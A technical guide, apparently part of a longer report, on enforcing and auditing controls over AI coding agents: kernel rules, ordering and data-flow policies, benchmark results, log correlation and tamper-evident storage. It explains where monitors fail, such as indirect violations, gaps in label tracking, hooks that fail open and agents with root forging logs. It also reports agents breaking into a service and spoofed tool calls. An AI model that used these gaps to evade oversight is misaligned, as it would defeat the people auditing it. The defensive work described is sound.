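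| Connect to an unlisted destination | BPF LSM, Sandlock, or no network except through a proxy | Package installation, documentation searches and some tests |

The list of blocked credentials should name particular files. Elastic found that projects routinely read their own `.env` files, so blocking those would break the application under test. The harness also has to read its own login file, so a rule that covers the entire process tree can't block that file without stopping the agent. A sandbox around only the commands the agent runs can hide the file from them.

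The kernel rule must block writes to `/etc/claude-code` but allow reads, because Claude Code reads its managed settings when it starts. According to its outline, vigil blocks every attempt to open a denied path, so adding `/etc/claude-code` to `denied_paths` could keep the harness from loading its own policy. Landlock and read-only views can block writes while allowing reads. A BPF LSM program has to check whether the process asked to write, and further hooks have to cover deletion and renaming.

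The list of permitted network destinations is the hardest to get right. The agent needs to reach the model provider, the code host, the package registry and DNS servers. A kernel hook receives an IP address, not a hostname, and large services often change their addresses and share them with other sites. A list of addresses may therefore permit unrelated sites, or block the registry when its address changes. Sandlock looks up hostnames only at the start, so a long session could lose access to a service that later changes its address.

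Even an accurate allowlist can break `npm install`. Some packages run an install script that downloads a program from another host (a browser-testing package may download an entire browser), and others come directly from a Git repository. If the kernel blocks one of these connections, npm may report only a failed download, and the agent may waste several turns trying other versions of the package.

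Installing packages separately from running the tests avoids much of this trouble. The installation commands can use the network and write to `node_modules` and npm's cache, but they have no access to credentials. The tests then run without an outside network, as in the bubblewrap command above. Wang and Zheng use the same example, in which Sandlock can withdraw network access when it detects the start of the test runner. They warn that matching a program's name only signals the change of phase and is not a security boundary. Other rules that depend on what the agent did earlier need a record of its past actions, which the next section covers.

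An organisation with many JavaScript projects can also run its own package mirror at a fixed address. The network list then needs only that address for most packages, and the mirror can store the extra downloads that popular packages need. A developer with a single project will probably find it easier to use a proxy that permits a few hostnames, adding missing ones during a trial period. In either case, a listed destination can still receive data that it shouldn't. Wang and Zheng note that an agent allowed to reach a model provider's address can also reach any other service at that address. For the few destinations where this matters, a proxy that checks the host and path of each request gives closer control than the kernel can.

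## Enforcing rules about the order of actions and the flow of data

The kernel rules described so far check each operation by itself. That works for "never open the SSH key", but not for "run the tests before committing" or "data read from `.env` must not reach the network". `git commit` is the same operation whether or not the tests have passed, and whether a connection is harmless depends on what the process read earlier. To enforce such rules, a control has to record earlier events and check each new operation against them.

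### How many project rules need a memory

ActPlane, the policy engine that Zheng and colleagues built on eBPF, has this kind of memory. They designed it after studying 1,361 policies in instruction files from 64 repositories. The operating system can enforce 607 of them (45%), because breaking them causes an event such as a program start or a file write. The others concern things like the tone of a message, which leaves no trace in the system, or the contents of a file, which a linter (a program that analyzes source code) can check better.

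Zheng and colleagues then had Codex, running GPT-5.5, translate all 607 policies into ActPlane's rule language. About 170 of the translations (28%) contain a condition on the order of events, and 95 track data from particular files. Even if the two groups don't overlap, more than half of the policies fall in neither. ActPlane can decide most of those from a single event, such as the deletion of a file in a data directory.

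Some policies also depend on the project. "Run the tests" may mean `npm test` in one repository and `go test ./...` in another, so Codex read the repository along with each policy. All 607 translations compiled, two of them only after a retry, and each cost $0.028. But a rule that compiles can still differ from what the policy's writer meant, and in a later experiment poor translations caused nearly all the false alarms.

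### The parts of a rule

This rule adapts one of ActPlane's published examples to a JavaScript project:

```
source AGENT = exec "claude"

rule tests-before-commit:
  block exec "git" "commit"
    if AGENT unless after exec "npm" "test" exits 0
    since write "src/**"
  because "Source files changed after the last passing test run.
           Run npm test, then commit."
```

- The source attaches a label, `AGENT`, to any process that starts the program `claude`.
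- The target is the operation to watch for, here the start of `git` with the argument `commit`.
- The effect is what ActPlane does about it. `block` refuses the operation through BPF LSM, `kill` ends the process, and `notify` only sends the agent a message.
- The gate, which starts at `unless`, suspends the rule while its condition holds. Here, `npm test` must have succeeded since the last change to a file in `src`.
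- The reason, after `because`, is the text that the agent receives.

In the 607 translated policies, 66% of the clauses use `notify`, 29% use `block` and 5% use `kill`, so most of the instructions became reminders. One published version of the rule above uses `kill`, which is safe here because the operation is only the start of `git`, and a process killed at that point commits nothing.

ActPlane needs Linux 5.8 or later, and root privileges to load its eBPF programs. On a machine without BPF LSM, its rules can notify or kill but not block.

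### One commit, event by event

In ActPlane, labels spread through new processes, files and network connections, much as they do in AgentLoupe. ActPlane normally adds labels without removing them, so every process that descends from the harness has the label `AGENT`.

A session under the rule could go like this:

| Event | What ActPlane records | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The harness starts as `claude` | The process has the label `AGENT` | Allowed |
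| The agent edits `src/cart.js` | A source file has changed | Allowed |
| `npm test` ends with exit code 1 | The gate stays closed | Allowed |
| The agent runs `git commit` | The process has the label, and the gate is closed | Refused, with the reason |
| The agent corrects the file, and `npm test` ends with code 0 | The gate opens | Allowed |
| The agent runs `git commit` | The gate is open | Allowed |
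| The agent edits `src/cart.js` again | The gate closes | Allowed |
| The agent runs `release.sh`, which calls `git commit` | The gate is closed | The commit is refused |

ActPlane blocks the last commit even though the tool call named only the script. It updates the gate's state at each event, so it doesn't have to search a log.

The gate is closed at the start of a session, before the agent has edited anything. A developer who asks the agent to fix a typo in the README therefore has to wait for one test run before the agent can commit. After a passing run, edits outside `src` leave the gate open. The gate opens when the test process exits, so a team whose subagents share a repository should test what happens if one edits a file during a run.

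The rule checks only that `npm test` exited with code 0, so an empty test can satisfy it as well as a good one. The agent may also have written both the tests and the script that npm runs. The rule covers only the operation specified in it, so any other program that can produce a commit needs its own clause.

When a rule matches, the kernel part of ActPlane reports the rule's number. A program outside the kernel looks up the reason, and an agent hook that runs after the tool call passes it to the model. Zheng and colleagues instruct users to register this hook in the project's `.claude/settings.local.json`. An organisation that uses `allowManagedHooksOnly` has to put it in managed settings instead, or the agent will receive only error codes. The kernel enforces the rule even if the hook fails.

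### Keeping the contents of a file off the network

Under ActPlane's published grammar, the rule about `.env` could look like this:

```
source SECRET = file "**/.env"

rule keep-secrets-local:
  block connect endpoint "*" if SECRET
  because "This process has read .env and may not open connections."
```

Information-flow control labels the programs and files that sensitive data reaches. For example, a script that reads `.env` receives the label `SECRET`. If the script writes the values to `notes.txt`, the file receives the label too, and a second program that reads `notes.txt` can no longer connect to anything.

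A label shows only that information may have flowed. The second program may have needed only a harmless first line from `notes.txt`, but ActPlane still restricts it. As labels accumulate, the rule covers more and more processes and files, a problem called over-tainting.

The rule above would block legitimate work within minutes. Many applications read `.env` when they start and then connect to the database it names, so their tests would fail. If the harness reads `.env` with its own file tool, it also receives the label and can't open a new connection to the model provider. A workable rule would label only a few files that the application never needs, such as deployment keys, or block only connections to outside addresses.

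ActPlane's language lets an administrator name a program that removes a label (declassification). None of the 607 policies needed this, but they came from short coding tasks, and long sessions collect more labels. Zheng and colleagues also suggest starting a new subprocess that does not inherit the labels. Either remedy needs protection from the agent, because rules that depend on a label no longer apply to a process that loses it.

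*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) warns that cautious labels can prevent an agent from finishing legitimate work, for example when it must follow outside documentation or release selected parts of a sensitive file. A language model makes this harder because it mixes text from many sources in one context. The paper considers softer labels that estimate how much an output reveals about the labelled data. These could reduce false refusals, but someone would have to decide how much an output may reveal.

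A false link can stop a build in ActPlane, whereas in the recording tools by Bao et al. and Cui et al. it gives an investigator an extra line to read.

Label tracking can also miss some data flows. ActPlane attaches labels to processes, files and network endpoints. An administrator should test whether these labels also carry across a pipe, since a shell's output returns to the harness through one. A rule on `connect` covers the opening of a connection but not each message sent over it.

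### Rules that an agent can add but not weaken

ActPlane groups rules into policy domains, each of which applies to one process tree. A child domain inherits its parent's rules and can add its own, but can't remove or weaken the inherited ones. For example, an administrator's domain might contain `tests-before-commit` and a rule against reading SSH keys. The agent could then add a rule limiting a subagent's writes to `docs`, and all three rules would apply to the subagent.

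An agent can add a rule during a session by submitting a compiled change, which a checker inside the kernel accepts or rejects. The checker rejects any change that removes an inherited label, alters an inherited effect, or adds a label that would satisfy the `unless` condition of a higher rule. Agents can't yet add ordering conditions during a session, so `tests-before-commit` has to be in the policy from the start.

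Whoever writes a rule can disable it, so rules that the agent wrote for itself give little protection once a prompt injection steers the agent, but the inherited rules still hold. ActPlane reads its policy from `actplane.yaml`, and the agent's account shouldn't have write access to the copy that the next session will load.

### Other systems that remember earlier events

*Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (Galletta, 2026) describes BPFENCE, which keeps a history for each process or container instead of labeling files. In the paper's example attack, a process reads an SSH key, connects to port 22 on another machine, and then starts a program. Each step is ordinary by itself, so BPFENCE allows the first two and kills the process at the third. According to Galletta, seccomp and Tetragon's filters can't express this rule because they check only the current event.

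BPFENCE also checks whether the kernel can enforce a rule. The kernel can block an event at an LSM hook but can only observe one at a tracepoint, so a rule that tries to block one at a tracepoint doesn't compile. This avoids the silent failure that is possible with Tetragon's `Override`.

Galletta proves that his monitors raise no false alarms and miss no violations, provided that every relevant event reaches them. False alarms and violations are defined by the policy as written, so the proof doesn't show that the policy is well chosen. It also assumes that the attacker doesn't try to evade the known rules. The software passes a process's history to its children, a feature the proof doesn't cover.

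Ordering rules can also apply to tool calls. For example, a retail agent may have to identify a customer before it opens an order. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, which checks a tool call while the model is still producing it and has the model try again if the call would break a rule. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, compliance rose from 77.4% to 100%. The design should produce full compliance, so the more informative result is that the share of tasks the agent completed within the rules also rose, from 71.8% to 75.2%.

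*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) checks tool calls against policies written in Lean 4, a programming language for machine-checked proofs. In customer-service tests, 411 of the 1,702 calls that LEANGUARD stopped came too early, mostly before the agent had identified the customer or read the record. But LEANGUARD can't predict the effect of a general shell command, so in a second benchmark it refused such commands. An agent that issues refunds can work without them, but this restriction makes LEANGUARD useless for an agent that writes software.

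A check on tool calls can look up who owns an order, which is information that kernel-level checks don't have. An agent with both business tools and a shell therefore needs both kinds of check.

### ActPlane against checks on tool calls

To compare ActPlane with other controls, Zheng and colleagues chose 38 rules from 15 repositories, 20 about single events and 18 about sequences. For each rule, a coding agent produced five traces, which are recordings of plausible work. Two traces obeyed the rule, though one resembled a violation. The other three broke it, one directly through a tool call, one through a script, and one through a file whose entry point looked harmless. This gave 76 compliant traces and 114 violations.

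The experiment replayed each trace and then let the agent, running the open model Qwen3.6-27B, continue for up to five tool steps. It compared five controls:

- a language model that allows or blocks each tool call;
- fixed text patterns applied to tool calls, as in a simple agent hook;
- FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), which labels data inside the agent's planning loop;
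- ActPlane without the reasons;
- ActPlane with the reasons.

| Control | Correct on 114 violations | Correct on 76 compliant traces | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model as filter | 44 | 48 | 48.4% |
| Text patterns | 38 | 48 | 45.3% |
| FIDES | 41 | 52 | 48.9% |
| ActPlane without reasons | 27 | 75 | 53.7% |
| ActPlane | 86 | 58 | 75.8% |

ActPlane's compliance rate, the share of correct outcomes, is (86 + 58) / 190 = 75.8%. All the controls did about equally well on direct violations. The three that check tool calls caught almost none of the violations hidden behind a harmless entry point, which is where ActPlane gained most.

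A violation counted as handled correctly only if the control caught it and the agent then learned of the problem and could work towards compliance. Without the reasons, ActPlane detected 86 of the 114 violations (75.4%), but the agent changed course in only 27 of those cases. With the reasons, ActPlane detected 88, and the agent changed course in 86. The rise from 53.7% to 75.8% therefore comes almost entirely from the agent changing course more often after a violation was detected. The rise doesn't measure how much harm ActPlane prevented, because a commit that the kernel refused did not happen even if the agent never understood why, and a `notify` rule would not have prevented the commit with or without the reasons.

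ActPlane also interfered wrongly more often when it gave the agent reasons, in 18 of the 76 compliant traces compared with one when it gave none. The rules were the same, so the likely explanation is that a mistaken warning does little damage if the agent never receives it. Rules that were too broad caused 17 of the 18 errors. Wrongly interrupting the agent in nearly a quarter of these cases would annoy most developers, although the compliant traces were deliberately close to the limit of what each rule allowed.

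ActPlane's developers built this benchmark, and they included indirect violations because they expected tool-call checks to miss them. The language model that ran the agent also judged the outcomes. The developers reviewed the doubtful verdicts and 50 random ones and agreed with all of them. In a second run with DeepSeek V4 Pro in these roles, ActPlane scored 77.4%, again the highest score. After the translating agent studied the 28 failures and revised its rules once, ActPlane handled 26 of them correctly. This shows that administrators can improve poor rules, but not how the revised rules would perform on new work.

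### Telling the agent why

Other experiments support giving reasons, though mostly with smaller effects. Sankar and colleagues compared a bare refusal with one that named the broken rule and gave a hint, using five Qwen models:

| | Bare refusal | Rule and hint |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls, including repeats | 983 | 719 |
| Refused actions that the agent later carried out properly | 34 of 620 (5.5%) | 48 of 526 (9.1%) |
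| Tasks completed | 68.9% | 70.9% |

The increase in completed tasks could be due to chance. The agents stopped repeating themselves more often than they found a permitted way to continue. Sankar and colleagues also wrote a program that searches for a permitted version of a refused call, such as a refund to the original payment method. It found one for 88 of the 252 refusals that a change of arguments might fix, but the agents never received these suggestions.

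*MetaPermit* (2026), a paper on another system for controlling tool calls, compared detailed refusals, generic refusals and silence on 70 attack cases. Detailed refusals gave the best results. Half of the refused agents still completed the user's task, and none of the attacks succeeded. An explanation might help an attacker rephrase a request, but that did not happen in these cases.

The wording of an error message also affects whether an agent recovers. According to *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (2026), agents that lacked a permission recovered in 53% of cases when the message named the login tool, but in only 28% when it asked them to re-authorize. The wording made almost no difference when the agent had used a wrong format or left out a field. Removing an unsuitable terminal command from one set of messages raised recovery by 37.5 percentage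 points. The reason in a kernel rule should therefore name a step that the agent can take, and someone has to update it when the project's commands change.

*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that all six small models tested became more likely to produce a failed call again after seeing it fail. They repeated it word for word in 19% of cases. The main cause was that the models copied the failed call from their context, and the error message did little to counteract this. For such models, a harness could leave the failed call out of the context or limit retries.

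### Complete coding tasks and unsafe requests

Zheng and colleagues also tested ActPlane on complete tasks from OctoBench, a benchmark that scores how well coding agents follow instructions. They used 21 of its 217 tasks, each with at least one instruction that the operating system could enforce. With ActPlane, the score for the user's request was 9.9 points higher than with no enforcement, and the score for implementation and tests was 9.7 points higher. The score for compliance, which ActPlane is meant to improve, was only 2.8 points higher.

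A separate agent running GPT-5.5 wrote the rules for these tasks and changed them 110 times during the work. Some of the gain may come from having a capable model watch the work and send advice. The test didn't separate this effect from that of enforcement, and it covered only 21 tasks.

The safety test was larger, using the 361 tasks in OpenAgentSafety. In these tasks, a request leads to something harmful, such as sending out credentials or falsifying financial records. Before each task, an agent read the description and wrote rules for it. Without ActPlane, 106 tasks ended unsafely. With ActPlane, 78 of these (74%) ended before the harm was complete. ActPlane also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it.

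The rules came from descriptions that often named the harmful action, or at least the files and commands involved. Writing rules is harder for an administrator who doesn't know the request in advance, or who is worried about prompt injection, where the harmful instruction arrives in the middle of the work. The 74% figure is therefore probably too optimistic for an ordinary developer's machine.

The 28 failures included harmful chat messages and harmful text in files, neither of which ActPlane examines. In others, the agent achieved the forbidden result inside a service, for example through an upload or a database change. The rule specified the right result, but ActPlane had no kernel hook for that way of reaching it. The service's own permissions are the better control in such cases.

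### Running time

ActPlane checks its rules at every relevant event, so the overhead depends on the operation and the number of rules. The table gives median times in microseconds on a 24-core machine when no rule matches.

| Operation | Without ActPlane | 1 rule | 32 rules | 100 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create a process (fork) | 48.94 | 52.06 | 74.05 | 69.33 |
| Start a program (exec) | 248.30 | 263.95 | 314.86 | 317.03 |
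| Open a file | 0.58 | 1.24 | 6.92 | 13.40 |
| Write to a file | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Open a connection | 0.58 | 0.61 | 1.98 | 3.17 |

ActPlane supports up to 128 rules, and the largest set of policies in the 64 repositories had 66 policies. With 100 rules, opening a file takes 23 times as long as usual, but this would add only about 0.6 seconds to a package installation that opens 50,000 files.

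Zheng and colleagues also measured two complete workloads. With 32 rules, a replay of 68 tool actions took 1.9% longer and a build of the Linux kernel took 6.5% longer. With 100 rules, the increase was at most 8.4%. A mistaken refusal adds far more time than these checks, because the agent then needs at least one more model response, which takes 2 to 10 seconds.

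## Combining and protecting the logs

The controls described so far can leave three separate records of an agent's work, each covering a different part of the path from the model to the operating system.

| Record | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Decision log | What the model requested and how the policy ruled | What the command's processes did |
| MCP proxy's log | What the harness sent to a server and what came back | What the server did with the request |
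| Kernel record | Which process started a program, opened a file or began a connection | Which tool call or prompt led to it |

None of these logs shows intent. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, separates the relations that software can log from those that someone has to infer. A log can show that an agent fetched a web page and later sent an email, but not whether the page supplied the recipient. To find out, an investigator has to replay the session without the page or track the flow of data during the run. The model's explanation doesn't settle the question, because it is only more text from the model.

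Transcripts also need checking against other records. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) cites an independent review of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The review found "tool-call spoofing" in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

### Joining the records

The decision log identifies a call by its session and `tool_use_id`, but kernel records contain neither. The simplest way to link the two is by the harness's process ID (PID). When Claude Code starts the hook program directly, the harness is the program's parent, so the program can log its parent's PID. It should also log the harness's start time, found in `/proc/<pid>/stat`, because Linux reuses PIDs.

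An investigator can then join the records in these steps:

1. Convert all times to UTC and correct for clocks that differ, such as that of a proxy on another machine.
2. Choose a session in the decision log, and note the host and the harness's process number and start time.
3. Choose a tool call. Its time window runs from the `PreToolUse` record to the `PostToolUse` record with the same `tool_use_id`.
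4. In the kernel records, find a child of the harness that started in this window with the command in its arguments.
5. Add that process's children, then their children, until there are no more. Take each parent from the child's first record, because Linux assigns a new parent when the original one ends.
6. Collect the file and network events of all these processes, including any that occur after the window closes.
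7. Match MCP requests by server, tool, arguments and time, unless the harness includes its `tool_use_id` in the request.
8. Note whether each link rests on a shared identifier, on descent or only on time.

Step 4 can return two matches if two subagents run the same command at once. The working directory may distinguish them, but if it doesn't, the report should keep both as candidates. Step 5 can miss a process that only copied itself, unless an eBPF tool followed the process tree. AgentSight automates much of the matching.

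### A permitted `npm test`

Suppose that Claude Code runs under the account `agent` and the model asks to run the project's tests. The audit rules given earlier record only changes to credentials, so the administrator has added a rule for reads of one file:

```
-a always,exit -F arch=b64 -F path=/home/agent/.aws/credentials -F perm=r -F auid=agent -F key=agent-read
```

All the records below are illustrative. The decision log contains two entries for the call:

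```json
{"time":"2026-10-05T14:25:31.371Z","event":"PreToolUse","host":"dev-17",
 "user":"agent","session_id":"abc123","tool_use_id":"toolu_02PQR",
 "harness_pid":4120,"harness_start":"2026-10-05T14:02:10Z",
 "cwd":"/home/agent/shop","tool":"Bash",
 "arguments":{"command":"npm test"},"verdict":"none"}
{"time":"2026-10-05T14:25:38.902Z","event":"PostToolUse",
 "session_id":"abc123","tool_use_id":"toolu_02PQR"}
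```

The MCP proxy logged a ticket search by a subagent during the same seconds:

```json
{"time":"2026-10-05T14:25:31.960Z","server":"tickets","server_pid":4133,
 "method":"tools/call","tool":"search","arguments":{"project":"SHOP"}}
```

auditd recorded seven events in the window. Here each event is condensed to one line with its time, serial number, system call, parent, process and object:

```
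14:25:31.412 48213 execve  ppid=4120 pid=4177 /bin/bash -c "npm test"
14:25:31.431 48214 execve  ppid=4177 pid=4178 npm test
14:25:31.688 48219 execve  ppid=4178 pid=4181 sh -c "node scripts/test.js"
14:25:31.694 48220 execve  ppid=4181 pid=4182 node scripts/test.js
14:25:32.010 48229 connect ppid=4120 pid=4133 192.0.2.40:443
14:25:32.104 48231 openat  ppid=4181 pid=4182 /home/agent/.aws/credentials
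14:25:32.190 48236 connect ppid=4181 pid=4182 198.51.100.23:443
```

Process 4177 is a child of the harness, started 41 milliseconds after the hook ran, and has `npm test` in its arguments. Its descendants are 4178, 4181 and 4182. Process 4182 opened the cloud credentials and began a connection 86 milliseconds later.

The connection to 192.0.2.40 falls in the same window but comes from process 4133, the ticket server, which is not a descendant of 4177. The proxy's log shows a search for that server 50 milliseconds earlier, which probably explains the connection. A join by time alone would have attributed both connections to the tests.

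The decision log alone shows only that the agent asked to run `npm test`, that the policy didn't object and that the command finished after 7.5 seconds. The joined records show that a script started by this command read a cloud key and then contacted an outside address. If the decision log also has an earlier `Write` call for `scripts/test.js` in the same session, the agent wrote that script itself.

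Even so, this doesn't prove theft, because a test that uses cloud storage also reads the credentials file and then connects to the cloud provider. auditd doesn't record what the script sent, so the investigator has to find out who owns the address and read the script. If the address isn't the provider's, the key needs replacing at once, and the provider's logs may show whether anyone has used it.

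*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent system can't be held accountable unless its records allow an audit. It lists five conditions: an auditor must be able to recover the actions, recover their context (including retries and approvals), determine whether they complied with policy, identify who or what was responsible, and trust the evidence. Checking a log against a policy can give three results: complied, violated or undecidable. If the log lacks a field that the policy depends on, the result is undecidable however many events the log contains. In the example, a rule such as "no outside connection after reading a credential" is undecidable from the decision log alone, but the joined records show a violation.

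A log of tool calls can miss many faults. Shah and Kathrotia ran 240 agent sessions, half with planted faults such as an approval used twice after a rollback. A log of tool calls alone revealed 16.7% of the faults, while records of everything the harness moved into or out of the model's context and memory revealed 98.3%. They had designed the faults around those movements, so the gap would probably be smaller for ordinary errors. Their records cover activity inside the harness and would complement kernel records, not replace them.

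### Kernel events without a tool call

Some kernel events will match no tool call, and most have an innocent explanation.

| Kernel event | Likely explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The harness starts the policy program | This is the agent hook itself | The program's path |
| The harness opens a connection | A request to the model provider or an update check | The destination |
| The harness reads a project file | The user mentioned the file with `@` | The session transcript |
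| An MCP server opens a connection | The server refreshes its data in the background | The server's process tree and normal destinations |
| Tests start after the call has ended | An earlier command left a watcher running that repeats the tests after each edit | The first tool call in that process tree |
| A program starts beneath cron | A scheduled job | The job's file and who last changed it |
| The harness starts a shell, but no hook record exists | The matcher missed the tool, or the hook timed out and failed open | The hook's settings and Claude Code's debug log |

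The last row should trigger an alert, because at best the agent hook missed something and at worst someone deleted the record. If the agent shares the developer's account, the developer's own commands will also appear without tool calls, but they will be outside the agent's process tree.

The opposite case, a tool call with no kernel event, is usually harmless too. The user may have refused the prompt, or the harness may have edited a file within its own process. But lost audit records can also leave a tool call without a kernel event, so the investigator should check auditd's `lost` counter before concluding that nothing happened.

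### Keeping the records out of the agent's reach

The local service described earlier, which runs under a separate account, should keep the decision log. It should accept new entries and offer no way to change old ones. On many Linux file systems, `chattr +a` makes a file append-only, so even its owner can't overwrite it. Root can remove this attribute, and log rotation has to be set up to work with append-only files.

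Local protection fails once an agent gains root, so the records should leave the machine as soon as possible. auditd can send its records through a plugin, and the decision service can send each entry as it writes it. The machine's credential for sending records should permit adding them but not reading, changing or deleting them. An agent that takes over the machine can then stop future records or send false ones, but it can't remove those that have already arrived.

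If each entry has a serial number, the receiving server can detect missing entries. If the machine also sends a short message every minute, the server can treat silence as a warning, much as Elastic does when an active machine sends no events. The server should also record when each entry arrives, because root can change the machine's clock.

Write-once storage can add another layer of protection by blocking the deletion of records before a set date. *NovaFabric*, Seyedkazemi Ardebili's (2026) report on his own open-source recorder for agent runs, describes support for such storage from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. However, a password logged by mistake also can't be deleted until that date.

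### What a hash chain detects

In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it:

```
hash(n) = SHA-256( hash(n-1) followed by entry n )
```

The following three entries use invented hashes, shortened to four characters:

| | Entry | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:19:44, write `scripts/test.js` | `0000` | `7c1e` |
| 2 | 14:25:31, run `npm test`, no objection | `7c1e` | `b209` |
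| 3 | 14:25:38, `npm test` finished | `b209` | `5fd4` |

To verify the log, a program recalculates every hash from the top. Suppose someone changes entry 2 to `npm run lint`. Its hash becomes, say, `91aa`, but entry 3 still contains `b209`, so the check fails. Other changes have different results:

| Change | Check of the chain alone | Check against a copy of `5fd4` kept elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
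| Edit or delete entry 2 | Detected | Detected |
| Swap entries 2 and 3 | Detected | Detected |
| Delete entry 3 | Not detected | Detected |
| Edit entry 2 and recalculate all later hashes | Not detected | Detected |
| Never record the command at all | Not detected | Not detected |

Whoever holds the whole chain can rewrite it, because anyone can calculate a hash. Storing a copy of the latest hash on another machine prevents this for entries up to that point. A digital signature also helps, as long as the account used to forge entries cannot access the signing key. Neither can reveal an event that was never logged. Only a comparison with an independent record, such as auditd's, could do that.

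Nian and colleagues rank records as unprotected (0), append-only (1), hash-chained (2) or signed (3). A signed record can still be false or incomplete. Kainan and Hershman note that a valid signature shows only that a particular signer produced the text. NovaFabric's verifier also distinguishes an intact record from a trusted one. For example, anyone can create a timestamp certificate and sign any time they like, so the verifier treats the time as an unverified claim unless the certificate traces back to an authority chosen by the person checking the record.

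Such protection adds little overhead. Nian and colleagues cite measurements of Aegis, a program that checks tool calls before they run and keeps a signed, hash-chained log. Across 1,000 calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, with 14.7 at the 95th percentile and 23.1 at the 99th. Most of this delay probably comes from sending the call to a local service and checking it. Shah and Kathrotia measured a median of 12 to 82 microseconds for each of their own hash-chained records, which averaged 524 bytes.

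### Tamper evidence in existing systems, and Omega

Few systems seem to offer this protection. Wang and colleagues found no mention of tamper evidence, signing or attestation in the descriptions of the provenance and monitoring systems they reviewed. If those descriptions are complete, whoever operates the agent could edit, shorten or reorder the log afterwards. This is acceptable for debugging, where the same people write and read the log, but not for an audit by outsiders.

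The survey by Wang and colleagues isn't exhaustive, because it followed citations from 15 starting works and may have missed features that a system's description omits. Aegis, NovaFabric and Metere's Enclawed software all chain their records, so the technique is available. Nian and colleagues found a similar result in a different selection, where only two approaches protected their records cryptographically.

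Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, describe a stronger arrangement called Omega. It runs agents in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor protects from the cloud operator. Omega's log works like this:

1. When the machine starts, the hardware and a small monitor measure the software as it loads, by taking its hashes.
2. The user asks for an attestation, a report of these measurements signed by the hardware, and compares it with the expected values.
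3. Agents have no direct access to the network or disk, so every request passes through Omega, which checks it against a policy.
4. Omega writes the request and the verdict to an append-only, tamper-evident log in protected memory.
5. Before an entry goes to untrusted storage, Omega encrypts it and adds a number from a trusted counter. If the operator restores an older copy of the log, the numbers no longer agree.
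6. Omega returns the relevant entries together with the agent's result.

A user can therefore check that a genuine copy of Omega wrote the log, which a hash chain alone can't prove. The operator also can't rewrite the whole log undetected, even though it is stored on the operator's disks. Bodea and colleagues also verified the attestation protocol with an automated prover, assuming that the hardware works correctly.

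Omega still can't record what a remote tool does after it receives a request, and it doesn't defend against physical or side-channel attacks. Bodea and colleagues tested a prototype without trusted boot or the hardware separation between the agents and the layers that supervise them, so their performance results describe an incomplete version. Omega needs AMD server processors and an Nvidia H100 graphics processor with confidential-computing features, so it isn't an option for a developer's laptop, where the practical substitute is to copy logs promptly to another machine.

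### Secrets and personal data

Combined logs reveal more than any single record and can show who worked on which files, when, and with which prompts and passwords. Sensitive data has to be redacted before an entry is added to the hash chain, because changing the entry later breaks the chain.

Automatic redaction misses a lot of sensitive data. NovaFabric scans its records for secrets with a common set of patterns, but Seyedkazemi Ardebili reports that the scan doesn't recognise private keys in PEM format, bearer tokens, passwords, database connection strings or most personal data. It's safer to leave out fields that nobody needs than to rely on redaction.

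A hash can replace a value that investigators only need to compare, such as an email address. An ordinary hash protects the address poorly, because an attacker can hash a list of likely addresses and look for a match. Shah and Kathrotia suggest keyed hashes, which an attacker can't test this way without the key.

Deletion conflicts with append-only storage. NovaFabric can encrypt personal data with a separate key for each person. If that person has a right to erasure, the administrator destroys the key, which makes the data unreadable but keeps the hashes valid. This works only for data that NovaFabric detected and encrypted when it made the record. A legal hold (an instruction to preserve evidence for a dispute) postpones the destruction of the key.

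Wang and colleagues point out that if an organisation removes sensitive parts of a log before showing it to an auditor, it may remove what the auditor has to check. They suggest committing to the log's structure (its entries, links and order) so that an auditor can detect deletions without seeing the arguments.

### How long to keep the logs

Kernel records take up far more space than decision logs. The small set of audit rules described earlier produced an estimated 216 MB a day, or about 39 GB per machine over six months. Elastic's 13 million events from 1,100 machines in two months average roughly 200 per machine per day. At 524 bytes each, six months of these events would take up about 19 MB per machine.

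A reasonable policy is to keep kernel records for about a month and decision logs for longer. After an incident, someone should copy the affected session's kernel records before they expire. Recordings of prompts and model responses should be kept for the shortest time because they contain the most personal data.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires high-risk AI systems to be capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. The system's provider (under Article 19) and the organisation that uses it (under Article 26) must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, such as data-protection law, provides otherwise. The Act doesn't prescribe auditd, hash chains or any other particular technique.

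These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

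A coding agent on a developer's computer will usually fall outside both groups. But Annex III also covers AI systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour, so an employer that uses an AI system to rate its developers from these logs could bring that system under the high-risk rules.

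## Testing the controls and putting them into force

An organisation that turns on all these controls at once will probably block ordinary work on some machines and miss agents on others. A safer order is:

1. List the agents and the machines they run on.
2. Record what the agents do, without refusing anything.
3. Work out which recorded actions the proposed rules would have refused.
4. Enforce a few fixed rules on a small group of machines.
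5. Add machines, then more rules, one change at a time.

### Listing the agents

Purchase records and software inventories miss agents that developers wrote themselves. Canale and Soulis divide the agents found on company computers into nine classes: command-line coding agents, desktop agents, code editors built around AI, AI extensions for ordinary editors, programs that run models locally, AI browsers, software frameworks, home-made scripts, and supporting programs such as MCP servers. They look for six kinds of evidence: the program's identity, its running processes, its network connections, installation records, configuration files, and traces of past use. On their test machine, Claude Code left all six kinds, while a home-made Python agent left only a network connection and a shell.

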